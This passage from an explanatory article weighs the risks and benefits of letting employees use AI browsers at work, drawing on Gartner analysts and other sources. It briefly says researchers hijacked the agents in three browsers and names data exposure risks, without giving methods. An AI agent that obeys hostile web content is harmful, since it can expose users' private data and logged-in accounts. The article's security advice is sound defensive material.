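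Dennis Xu, one of the report's three analysts, writes in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* that these browsers send what is on the user's screen to an outside company's servers, sometimes without the user noticing. Their default settings favour convenience, and many store usage data for long periods. Researchers found a critical flaw in the Atlas browser within days of its launch. Agents also make mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* adds the risk that employees will have the browser complete their cybersecurity training.

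The main argument for allowing AI browsers is that they save work. ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business* quotes Francis Fabrizi, an analyst who says they do "drudge work" much faster, for example by combining information from all of a user's open tabs. Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, agrees that the gains are real but questions whether companies' security can cope with an agent with so much access. Neither gives a measurement. Berschadski gives more specific examples, such as an agent that logs in to several billing sites each month and reconciles the invoices. But that agent needs private data and access to several logged-in sites, so it is also one of the harder ones to protect.

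Gartner's advice came before Lockdown Mode and about a week before Google published its design for Chrome, so some of Gartner's objections are weaker now. Others still apply, since Zenity could hijack the agents in three browsers in August 2026. The Trajectory Labs test doesn't settle the matter, because it covered none of these products.

Blocking AI browsers also leaves gaps, because many employees already bypass the approval process for AI, according to Delinea's survey. If the company blocks these browsers without offering an alternative, some employees will paste customer data into a personal account, where no filter or DLP rule applies. Employees are more likely to follow a ban if the company provides an approved tool for the most common tasks.

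Xu sets sensible conditions for a trial rather than arguing for a permanent ban. The company first reviews the service behind the browser. It then chooses people who understand AI tools well, limits them to low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and switches off data retention. He also suggests starting with a supplier that already stores the company's data, to avoid adding another outside company.

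For the account managers, this would mean keeping AI browsers away from the customer database for now but allowing them for public research in a logged-out session. They would lose little, because the second agent described earlier can still write the summary. A finance team that wants an agent to collect invoices from billing sites can't divide the work as easily. The team should wait until it can limit the agent to those sites and has tested with dummy invoices that the limits work.
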